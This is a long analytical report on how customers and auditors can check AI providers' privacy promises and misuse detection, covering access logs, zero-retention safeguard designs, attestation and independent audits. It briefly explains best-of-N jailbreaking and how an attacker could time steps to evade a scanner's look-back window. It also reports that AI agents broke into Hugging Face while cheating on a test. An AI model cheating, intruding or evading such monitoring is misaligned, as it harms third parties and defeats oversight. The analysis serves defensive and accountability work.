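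Customers can do a limited test themselves by using views they know about from another source. A customer might report a fault, receive an email from an Anthropic engineer who has clearly read the relevant messages, and then check the log for matching events. If there are none after two business days, the customer has found a missing record. If 30 known views all appear in the log, the upper limit on missing views is about 10%, by the rule for clean samples in the previous section. That limit assumes that the known views are typical, and they probably aren't, because staff who write to customers about what they've read are likely to be using the official tools.

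A log can be complete and still contain false entries. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* advises designers of these systems to be clear about what the entries claim and to consider who can verify those claims. If an employee opens a celebrity's messages out of curiosity and selects "safety review" as the reason, the proofs will show only that Anthropic recorded this reason and hasn't changed it since. This is still useful because the company can't later give a different reason without contradicting its own signed record.

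An access log's usefulness depends on whom the customer distrusts. It protects well against a single employee who misuses the normal tools, because the tools create the event and the employee can't delete it. It protects much less against a company that wants to hide something, since the company controls the tools, the log and the signing key. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify and control AI models during use, and found that 15 had a commercial technical basis. Ansari warned that this readiness holds only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. Access Transparency was not among the 20, but its customers also depend on the company's cooperation to know whether every view was logged.

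### Who gets no log

Anthropic enables Access Transparency on request for organisations it considers eligible. Even then, the service covers only some of the ways people use Claude.

| Where people use Claude | Does Anthropic record staff views for the customer? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary requests to the Claude API, Claude Code with an API key, and Claude Platform on AWS | Yes, once Anthropic has enabled the service |
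| Batch and Files APIs, and the Playground for testing prompts | No |
| Claude for Enterprise seats, Claude for Work, Cowork and Claude in Chrome | No |
| Free, Pro, Max and Ultra accounts | No |
| Amazon Bedrock, and Claude on Google Cloud where Google manages the service | No; Anthropic refers customers to those platforms' own controls |
| Microsoft Foundry | No |

Companies that serve Claude to their own end users are also ineligible, so the service does not protect people who use Claude through another company's app. For eligible organisations, Anthropic guarantees coverage only for content written after it enables the service, and coverage may take up to two hours to begin.

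Consumers can't get the log, although they have fewer other ways to hold the company to account. A large business can negotiate its contract and ask its account manager about an odd event, but someone who has told Claude about an illness or a divorce has to rely on the company's general statement about who reads flagged chats.

The service also excludes automated processing, except when an automated system preserves content. Anthropic's classifiers and abuse-detection systems examine messages without creating access events, so software could have scanned every message even if the feed is empty. Anthropic states this openly, and the exclusion makes sense because logging every automated scan would make the few human views hard to find.

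A customer can also lose access to the records through its own settings. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API 常见问题*, a Chinese version of its FAQ from September 2026, switching off the Compliance API stopped the delivery of Access Transparency events, and the customer couldn't later recover any activity that Anthropic hadn't recorded in the meantime. Anthropic now says it keeps recording staff access while the API is off and returns the events when the customer switches it back on. The newer rule is safer for customers because a careless or dishonest administrator can no longer create a permanent gap in the records.

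### What other companies log

Most audit logs in the AI industry record the actions of customers rather than those of the provider's staff. Ansari found, from vendor pages saved in May 2026, that four providers had products that trace requests to identified accounts and keep logs that regulators or auditors can inspect. Amazon identifies each customer and records activity through its CloudTrail service. Google always logs administrators' actions, but customers must separately enable logs of access to data. OpenAI provides audit logs through the interface that administrators use to manage users, projects and keys. Anthropic holds several security certifications and in some circumstances collects identity documents. These measures help a provider or regulator trace a suspicious request to a customer, but they don't show the customer whether one of the provider's employees read the request.

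Google separately logs its staff's access to customer data. Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* describes the service, which has the same name as Anthropic's and is enabled by default for every Google Cloud organisation. An entry gives the resource, the action, the time, the reason, and information about the person, such as their location. An older version of the page also lists the method, for example an internal read. In November 2025 Google added details of the administrator's access permissions, according to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency release notes*.

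Google Cloud explains that the reason can include the case number of a support request. A customer can compare that number with its own record of the request, whereas one of Anthropic's codes gives the customer only a category. If an entry cites a case that the customer never opened, either the entry is wrong or the access was unjustified.

Google offers a similar log for its office software. Google Workspace's *Access Transparency* lists the services that write these records, including Gmail, Calendar, Chat and Drive, and the kinds of content covered, such as email subjects, bodies and attachments. It suggests that customers use the logs to verify that Google staff are accessing data for valid business reasons. As with Anthropic's log, customers can assess the reasons given in the entries they receive but can't establish that they have received every entry. A business that uses Gemini or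 Claude through Google Cloud should also check that the log covers employees who review prompts for abuse as well as those who answer support requests.

| Company | Record for customers | Information about staff access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff-access feed, on request for eligible organisations | Team, time, message ID and one of four reason codes |
| Google Cloud | Staff-access log, on by default | Resource, action, time, reason, and details such as location |
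| OpenAI | Audit logs for administrators | None that Ansari describes |
| Microsoft | Ansari did not examine Azure | Microsoft says a manager must approve each reviewer's access |

Ansari's list doesn't include a staff-access log for OpenAI, but this is only weak evidence that OpenAI lacks one, because the list also omits Google's log, which existed when Ansari saved the vendor pages. OpenAI's customers would need such a log to check the company's account of how its reviewers handle flagged conversations.

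A log from OpenAI wouldn't record what Microsoft's staff read on Azure, because Microsoft runs its own abuse monitoring there and its own employees review the prompts. Ansari left Azure out, reasoning that it is essentially OpenAI's product with Microsoft's business controls added and that the findings would largely overlap, but that reasoning doesn't hold for staff access. Microsoft requires a manager's approval, which might well prevent needless reading, but this is an internal step. To check that Microsoft had followed its rule, a customer would need a record of each approval and each view that followed.

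## Can system design make a privacy promise checkable?

A customer who reads an access log still has to trust that staff can't read the text without being logged. System design can reduce the need for that trust, for example by storing the text where the company's staff can't open it and letting customers confirm this. OpenAI and Anthropic both began building such systems for business customers in 2026, while disagreeing over whether a developer has to hold its customers' data to catch sophisticated misuse.

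### The dispute over 30 days

Under zero data retention, a developer can check each request as it arrives but can't compare it with last week's. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one, and either conversation alone could come from a student.

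Attackers can also succeed by trying many times. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic is worried about "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through. If each version has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 300 does is about 95% (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>). A filter that judges one request at a time can't take the earlier attempts into account.

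Anthropic concluded that it had to keep the data. Its 30-day retention rule for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which overrides zero data retention, took effect on 9 June 2026. Anthropic left consumer plans unchanged because it already stored consumers' chats. In an August risk report, it called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests, but predicted that customers would dislike it, and some did. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because it would have had to expose its private questions.

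Anthropic's argument shows that a developer needs some record of past requests, but not that it needs 30 days of full text. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the company never argued for 30 days specifically. Counting each account's refused requests would expose the 300 rewordings without storing any of them. It wouldn't expose Houze's attacker, who might never receive a refusal, or someone who spread the attempts over 50 accounts. Catching these attackers requires comparing conversations, but software can do that.

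OpenAI took this position on 19 August 2026, when it previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP). Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) about two weeks later. As a stopgap, Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy let eligible businesses use the Fable models with zero data retention for their internal applications. This exception is hard to reconcile with the claim that retention is essential. Anthropic may have judged that these businesses posed little risk, but it had cited stolen customer credentials as a reason for monitoring, and thieves can steal a reputable company's credentials too.

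### Anthropic's design

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out the plan, and press reports from the public beta, which opened on 23 November 2026, add details. With all the options enabled, an exchange with Claude goes through these steps:

1. An employee or AI agent at the customer sends a prompt. Claude answers it, and Anthropic's real-time classifiers check the exchange as before.
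2. Anthropic's system moves the prompt and reply to storage in the customer's own cloud account and deletes its temporary copy. The customer encrypts the stored text with its own key, decides who may open it and keeps the audit log.
3. Automated software scans the stored text for patterns across requests, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or signs of stolen credentials.
4. If the software finds such a pattern, it creates a "Safety Case". This lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts, but contains no prompts or replies.
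5. The customer's security staff look up the transcripts, decide whether they show misuse and report back to Anthropic.

Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which does occasional 15-minute scans. Customers must still keep the data for 30 days, he said. As of September, Anthropic hadn't disclosed how long a period the software examines at once. The length matters because an attacker who knew that the software looked back only a week could wait eight days between steps.

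Anthropic learns more than its September announcement suggested. The announcement said that flags "go directly to the customer". Turow said in November that Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the related data. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, describes what Anthropic receives as monitoring metadata.

The arrangement also depends on how a business buys Claude. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that on Amazon Bedrock, and on Google Cloud when Google manages the service, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and all the data stays in that provider's environment. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a business that enables only one of them doesn't get the whole design.

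### OpenAI's design

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system with two places to store the text. One is infrastructure that the customer controls. The other, which OpenAI was still developing in August, is OpenAI's own storage, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. In both cases, automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.

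When the system detects possible misuse, OpenAI receives only the category and severity, while the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own systems and can choose to show OpenAI the relevant text if it wants to appeal or explain.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
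|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | The customer's own cloud account | Storage the customer controls, or OpenAI's storage |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
| What examines the text | Anthropic's software, which the cloud provider operates on some platforms | OpenAI's automated systems |
| What the developer learns | An alert and metadata | Category and severity |
| What the customer learns | A Safety Case with transcript IDs | The full alert |
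| Who reads flagged text | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI's only if the customer shares it |
| Rollout | Public beta for eligible customers since November 2026 | Began in September 2026 |

The September date for PSP comes from a Russian news report, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). OpenAI's API terms now list PSP among the data controls for approved customers, who must set up their own storage and meet further requirements in a separate guide. Neither design covers consumer accounts.

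In both designs, software that the developer wrote has to decrypt the text to scan it. DeepLearning.AI's main criticism is that "our employees can't see it" differs from "our systems can't see it". A customer who holds the key can cut off the scanner, but while the scanner works, the customer's secrecy depends on what that software does with the text.

### The exceptions

Even for customers with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps any submitted image that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that a person can review it. It does this because it has a legal duty to report such material. When the classifier flags a lawful image by mistake, an OpenAI employee looks at that customer's image.

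Under a clause called "Safety Retention", OpenAI can also make particular models ineligible for zero data retention for a specific customer, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It must notify the customer in writing. If its classifiers then mark any of that customer's content on those models as a potential violation, OpenAI may keep that content and let its staff read it.

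Another clause, "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing", lets OpenAI withdraw zero data retention after written notice, but it doesn't mention severe risk. OpenAI then keeps the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and its staff don't read it "unless required by applicable law". The API terms don't state who holds the keys to these logs. If the customer alone held them, OpenAI's staff could not read the logs even under a legal order, so either OpenAI has some way to decrypt the logs or its lawyers wrote the exception as a precaution. For one type of request, OpenAI says it may retain flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated safety review.

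Some exceptions come from ordinary product features. Anthropic keeps files that customers upload through its Files API until the customers delete them, whatever their retention agreement, and it stores some cached data for up to 24 hours when customers use structured outputs. OpenAI's interfaces for files, saved conversations and agents are also ineligible for zero data retention.

Broad exceptions make a promise harder to test. In its *Zero data retention* terms for Claude Code, Anthropic promises not to store prompts after replying "except where needed to comply with law or combat misuse". If a customer discovered a stored prompt, Anthropic could say it needed the prompt to combat misuse, and the customer would have no record to disprove this. OpenAI's duty to give written notice is easier to test, because a customer that finds retained text but never received a notice has evidence of a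 broken term.

### How remote attestation works

Customers would need less trust if they could check which software handles their text. Ideally, that software would compute on encrypted text without ever decrypting it, but *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on confidential AI services, describes the cryptographic methods for this as too slow for large language models. The practical alternative is confidential computing, in which a processor decrypts data only inside a sealed area that the machine's owner can't normally inspect. Remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware, is meant to let customers check which software is running in that area.

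1. **Measure the code.** As the machine starts, it hashes each component before running it and adds the result to a running total: new total = SHA-256(old total ‖ SHA-256(component)). The final total is the measurement, and any change to the firmware, operating system or application alters it.
2. **Sign the measurement.** The processor signs it with a secret key that its manufacturer certifies. The signed statement also includes a random number that the customer has just sent, so nobody can replay an old statement, and a public key whose secret half exists only in the sealed area.
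3. **Compare it with a published build.** The customer's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the measurement with that of a software release that outsiders can inspect. If the source code is also public and builds identically every time, anyone can compile it and get the same number.
4. **Send the data.** Only if everything matches does the customer's software encrypt the prompt to the public key from step 2. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) compares this to unlocking private data inside a vault after proving that the vault is genuine.

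Suppose an operator promises to save nothing, then adds a line of code that copies every prompt to a disk. The measurement changes, and customers' software refuses to connect. But if the published release already contained that line, the measurements match and the prompts are saved anyway. Attestation therefore protects customers only if somebody competent has read the published code. It also protects them much less if the operator supplies the expected measurement privately, because customers then learn only that the operator is running the code it chose.

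### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-known public example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024. It uses servers with Apple's own chips to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Before sending a request, the device checks the server's attested measurement of its software against a public transparency log of Apple's releases, and it won't send data to a server whose software isn't listed. Apple also promised to publish the software image of each production release within 90 days for outside researchers to examine.

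Several other design choices close the gaps left by an access log. The servers have no remote login for engineers and can send out only specified kinds of logs and measurements, so an engineer fixing a fault has no ordinary way to copy users' text. Each server deletes a request after answering it. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address from Apple, which makes it harder to direct one person's requests to a server that has been tampered with.

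Users still have to trust Apple's hardware, because Apple designs the chips that sign the measurements. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that Google and Meta run comparable systems and says users still have to trust hardware makers, network operators and abuse monitoring, among others. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. By attaching equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory, they extracted keys that Intel processors use for attestation. An attacker with such a key could sign a false measurement so that it looks genuine. The attack requires physical access to the server, and a company has that access in its own data centre.

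Apple's system also doesn't resolve the dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic. It keeps no data between requests, so nobody could find Houze's attacker by looking through past requests.

### What customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can check

EFS gives customers good evidence about the stored copy. The text is in their own cloud account, where the cloud provider can log each use of their encryption key. A customer can see when the scanner decrypted something, spot unexpected decryptions, and withdraw the key. The cloud provider writes this log, whereas Anthropic itself provides the staff-access log. On Bedrock the evidence is less independent, because Amazon runs the storage, the key service and the log as well as the safeguards.

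The customer's log doesn't cover copies elsewhere. Claude has to process a prompt as readable text to answer it, and this happens on the provider's servers before the text reaches the customer's storage. A second copy made at that point would not show up in the customer's account.

| Promise | What the customer can check | What rests on the provider's word |
|---|---|---|
| The stored text is under the customer's control | Its own storage settings and keys | That no second copy exists |
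| Only the scanner opens the stored text | Its own log of key use | What the scanner does with the text afterwards |
| Only an alert leaves the scanner | The alert it receives itself | That nothing else leaves |
| Nobody reads a prompt during processing | Nothing in EFS or the August preview of PSP | The whole promise |

OpenAI is working on the approach in the last row. On 25 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of customers was testing Private Inference, which is part of the same business package as PSP. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes the feature as processing prompts in attested, isolated hardware. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese technology report, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how it had built the feature, who was testing it or when it would launch. Whether customers can check it the way iPhones check Apple's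 servers will depend on whether OpenAI publishes the builds.

Attestation could also cover the scanner. In the abstract of the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that confidential computing and remote attestation can support safety checks without making human access the default. Tetali also lists problems these designs must solve, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Every update changes the measurement, for example, so customers have to trust the company again unless someone inspects the new version.

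OpenAI's August preview and API terms do not mention attestation for PSP, though the terms refer readers to a technical white paper. A white paper can explain the design, but a customer would still need a signed measurement and a published build to confirm that OpenAI runs the system described in the paper.

A developer could make its scanner checkable without showing attackers how it detects them. It could publish a small program that loads the secret classifier, passes it the text and outputs only a label. With ten categories and four levels of severity, there would be 40 possible labels, so each label could carry at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. Even a classifier built to leak customers' text could then put only about 665 bytes, roughly a paragraph, into the labels of 1,000 alerts. The program would also have to control the timing of alerts, which could carry information too. Customers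 could use attestation to confirm the limit on what can leak, without seeing the classifier.

### Clio and later ways to summarise usage

Developers also want to know how people generally use their models, without having staff read the chats. Anthropic's early system for this was Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues presented in *Clio* (2024). Claude noted features of each conversation, such as its topic, under instructions to leave out identifying details. Software grouped similar conversations, Claude summarized each group, and Clio dropped groups with too few users. Claude checked the summaries for private information before employees saw them.

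Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. They also ran it on a million real Claude conversations. Anthropic's safety staff used Clio to find misuse that their classifiers had missed, including a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce search-engine spam. It also raised false alarms, for example by flagging job seekers who were revising their CVs. For safety work, Anthropic could link groups of conversations back to individual accounts under stricter access rules, so the privacy of a Clio result depended on which version staff used.

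Outsiders can reproduce Clio's method but not its findings. Programmers have written open-source versions and can run them on public chat datasets, but only Anthropic can run Clio on Claude users' conversations. For its Economic Index, which began in 2025, Anthropic used Clio to measure which work tasks people bring to Claude, and it released the aggregated data. Readers can recompute the charts from that data, but they can't check the data itself without the conversations.

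OpenAI took a similar approach in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), where automated classifiers labelled messages that no researcher read. The researchers compared the classifiers' labels with human judgements on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Others can repeat that comparison, which makes it the most checkable part of the study, but the classifiers may perform differently on ordinary ChatGPT messages.

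Clio's privacy protection relies on a model following instructions and on a minimum group size. An attacker could get round the minimum by sending many fake chats that resemble a target's, so that the target's conversation ends up in a group large enough to publish. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Google, replaces these rules of thumb with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one conversation can affect the output. For any two collections of chats D and D′ that differ by one conversation, and any set S of possible results, a method M must satisfy

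Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where δ is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 1, the presence of one person's conversation can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. The method achieves this by adding random noise to counts. An error of 50 makes no practical difference to a group of 10,000 conversations, but it can hide a group of 20. Misuse campaigns are often small, so the better a summary protects individuals, the less use it is for finding abusers.

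In 2025, Google combined differential privacy with confidential computing to study how people use its Recorder app. A language model summarised data inside sealed hardware, which released only totals with noise added, and Google published the processing code so that outsiders could check what could happen to the data. An AI developer could similarly publish a program that counts unflagged misuse and run it in attested hardware. Readers would then know, without seeing any conversations, that the published program had produced the count, but they would still have to trust that the developer had given it the right conversations.

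### When only the customer sees the flags

PSP and EFS make a privacy claim easier to check partly by moving the evidence of misuse to the customer, who is also the best judge of many threats. If a thief uses a bank's credentials to run Claude at night, the bank's security staff know who should have been working, and they want to stop the thief as much as Anthropic does. They can also recognise an authorised security test that would look like an attack to an outsider.

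The arrangement works badly when the customer is the one misusing the model. A front company for fraudsters would receive the alerts about its own fraud, learn which conversations triggered them, and report that those conversations were harmless. OpenAI would still have its category and severity label and could act on that information. Both companies also restrict these systems to eligible customers, which should keep out most front companies. It is harder to exclude a senior employee who abuses a model at a legitimate company and can influence its security team.

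Precision also becomes harder for the developer to measure. Suppose the software creates 1,000 Safety Cases, of which 400 are real misuse. Customers confirm all 300 cases in which an outsider stole credentials, but only 20 of the 100 in which the culprit was inside the customer's company. The developer would calculate a precision of 32% instead of 40%, and might respond by making the detector less sensitive to the cases that customers were hiding.

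Recall becomes harder to estimate too, because the developer's staff can no longer read a random sample of unflagged conversations. Customers could read samples of their own conversations, but few have a reason to pay for it. An automated reviewer could examine a sample, as OpenAI's terms for Private Retention appear to allow, though it may miss the same misuse as the first detector.

Attacks spread across several customers may also be harder to detect. A thief with credentials from ten customers could carry out one step of an attack through each. If the software scans each customer's storage separately, each scan would find only a harmless-looking fragment. Neither company explains in its announcement whether its system can link activity across customers without mixing their data.

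Because customers receive the alerts, they gain one new way to test detection. With the developer's permission, a business could stage an attack across several sessions and see whether a Safety Case appears. By varying the gap between sessions, it could also estimate how far back the software looks. A malicious customer could run the same experiment, which may be one reason for Anthropic not to publish the length of that window.

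Customers can also act as a second source for the developer's claims. When Anthropic reported on the hacking group GTG-1002, only Anthropic held the Claude conversations. If a similar campaign ran through an EFS customer's account, that customer would hold the flagged transcripts. It could then confirm or dispute the developer's description of them, provided it investigated within 30 days or saved a copy.

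False alarms can push customers to give up some of their privacy. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details of how it would handle them. A business that OpenAI wrongly restricts can appeal by sharing its text, and if it depends on the model, it may feel it has little choice. Its employees have no say in that decision, because these designs protect the business's text from the developer but don't protect employees' prompts from their employer. Prompts that would have disappeared under zero data retention now stay for 30 days in storage that the employer controls.

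Without seeing any of this text, developers could publish how many alerts their systems raised, how many customers replied, and how many alerts those customers confirmed as misuse. A low response rate would suggest that many alerts were going to queues that nobody staffed.

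## What does an independent audit establish?

An outside auditor can examine evidence that customers never see, including the software that writes an access log and the conversations that no classifier flagged. An audit could therefore test claims about privacy and misuse detection better than any published count. How well it does so depends on what question the auditor is hired to answer and how much evidence it receives, and AI companies have so far had a large say in both.

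### The certificates companies cite

AI developers often answer businesses' questions about security with a certificate, commonly SOC 2 Type 2 or ISO 42001. Anthropic has announced that it holds the ISO certificate, according to *Anthropic achieves ISO 42001 certification for responsible AI*, an entry in Plushcap's catalogue of companies' blog posts.

SOC 2 is a framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants that accounting firms use to examine a company's controls, meaning the procedures and technical settings that are supposed to keep customers' data safe. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add other topics, such as confidentiality and privacy. A customer therefore can't tell from a SOC 2 badge alone whether the accountants looked at privacy. In a Type 1 report, the accountants assess the design of the controls on a given date.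 In a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months to a year.

Suppose a developer requires a manager to approve each employee's access to user conversations, as Microsoft says it does on Azure. The auditor picks 60 accesses from the year's records and finds an approval for every one. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule for clean samples, up to about 5% of all accesses could still lack approval, which would be 1,000 if there were 20,000 accesses that year.

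A few deliberate violations are even harder to find. If one employee opened a former partner's chats ten times among those 20,000 accesses, a sample of 60 would have only about a 3% chance of including any of the ten. The auditor also draws the sample from the company's own records, so it can't include an access that nobody recorded.

A larger sample would tighten the limit, to 0.1% with 3,000 clean records. But no number of access records would reveal the system's recall, because the auditor is testing whether staff followed a procedure, such as reviewing each flag within two days. A developer whose classifiers flagged one fraudster in ten would pass that test as long as its staff handled every flag properly.

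ISO 42001 is a 2023 international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. A certifier checks that the company has an AI policy, makes particular people responsible for it, assesses its risks and corrects its failings. The standard doesn't set a minimum share of misuse that a company must catch. A company could probably earn the certificate even if it recorded in its risk assessment that it doesn't know how much misuse it misses, as long as it had a process for dealing with that risk.

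Good controls don't guarantee reliable figures. Ernst & Young approved Meta's controls over its enforcement data for one quarter, but Grimm found that some of the company's figures had changed in that quarter without explanation.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of AI developers that go much deeper than certificates do. It defines these audits as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Auditors would also compare the developer's practices with its own policies, regulations and the industry's best practice. The proposal covers "frontier" AI, meaning models no more than a year behind the most capable ones.

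Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. They call the grades AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
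| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out deception by the company on any significant matter | Not yet feasible |

Auditors would get more access at higher levels. Depending on the audit, they might interview staff and examine a model's internals and training, as well as the company's use of computing power and its governance records. To protect the most sensitive material, a few auditors could read it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them.

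These levels limit what anyone can currently establish about a privacy claim. An AAL-1 auditor could check that the access log matches the company's description of it. At AAL-2, the auditor could also ask engineers how they open user data when the usual tools fail. But only an AAL-4 audit could reliably rule out that a company's managers were secretly keeping a second copy of users' prompts, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at that level.

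Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, weak information security, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They mention theft of user data under information security. Reading users' chats without good reason isn't quite theft, but an audit of a company's security claims would cover its claim that employees don't do this.

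They also warn that an audit's conclusion can go out of date within days, which is a particular problem for misuse detection. If an auditor measures recall in March and the company raises the flagging threshold in April, the published figure no longer describes the system. They propose that each report state the conditions under which its findings hold, and that the findings lapse when those conditions change. For a detection claim, the conditions would include the threshold and the version of each classifier.

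Many of the 27 organisations listed with the authors, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, already assess AI companies and would gain from more demand for audits. That doesn't make the argument wrong. The proposal's safeguards against bad auditors include a body to oversee them, modelled on the US board that oversees the firms that audit public companies, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

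### How much access an auditor needs

Companies resist giving auditors access to their models because they fear exposing trade secrets. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compared what an auditor gains from deeper access, more test queries and more computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, gave them different amounts of each resource, and measured how well each combination worked. Combinations that produced equally good audits show how much of one resource makes up for less of another, such as how many extra queries make up for less access.

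They tried this on three tasks:

- **Estimating bias.** The auditor estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, using 4 to 100 queries. Across 1,650 small classifiers, more queries and computing power helped more than deeper access.
- **Catching a cheating developer.** The auditor had to spot when a developer had passed off a classifier's response to one input as its response to another. Here access to the classifier's internal calculations was decisive.
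- **Detecting lies.** The auditor judged whether four large language models were lying. Seeing one layer of a model's internal calculations gave most of the benefit. When the lies were of a kind the auditor hadn't trained on, further access didn't always help, but computing power did.

None of these tasks involved monitoring users, though Goyal and colleagues suggest that others could extend the method to documentation and logs. Two of the tasks resemble parts of an audit of misuse detection. Recall is a rate, like the bias gap, so an auditor estimating it probably needs a large sample of conversations more than access to the model's internals. An auditor who suspects that the company has tampered with the sample is like the auditor trying to catch a cheat, and needs to see the system that produced the evidence. The resemblance is loose, since the classifiers in the first task took only five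 inputs each.

The usual dispute about trade secrets may matter less here than in other audits, because an auditor could measure recall without access to the model's weights, which developers guard most closely. The auditor would need users' conversations, though, and users have the most reason to object to that.

### Six days at OpenAI

A 2026 investigation showed how much an auditor depends on the company for evidence. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices to investigate. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days and seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

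The visit was originally planned to last two days. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, published in October 2026, adds that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Under the original plan, they would have had to draw conclusions from an incomplete record. These researchers could at least see that something was missing, but an auditor given a tidy sample of user conversations might not notice that the awkward ones had been removed.

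METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. They said they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's feedback but, apart from the redactions, removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that they worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. The report is probably accurate, but its tone may be gentler than the evidence deserved.

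### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Within a week, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting company Accenture as its first partner. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would test models and their safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments". Those commitments could in principle include its promises about user data.

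METR got deeper access a month later. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

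Without customer data, METR can't read a sample of unflagged conversations to estimate what Anthropic's classifiers miss, or compare an entry in the access log with the chat the employee opened. It could still gather useful evidence on both questions by interviewing reviewers, reading the code that creates log entries, planting test cases, and asking for Anthropic's estimates of the classifiers' miss rate.

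Restricting auditors' access to user data is reasonable, because every extra reader reduces users' privacy. Campaigners for stronger evaluation accept this too. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, calls for companies to give evaluators the same access as their own "highly privileged employees", with exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

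OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company as saying the first assessments would focus on models during training and internal use. He welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms for publishing |
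|---|---|---|
| Faculty, at Anthropic | Models, their behaviour and their safeguards | At an early stage, and more limited than METR's |
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
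| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable |

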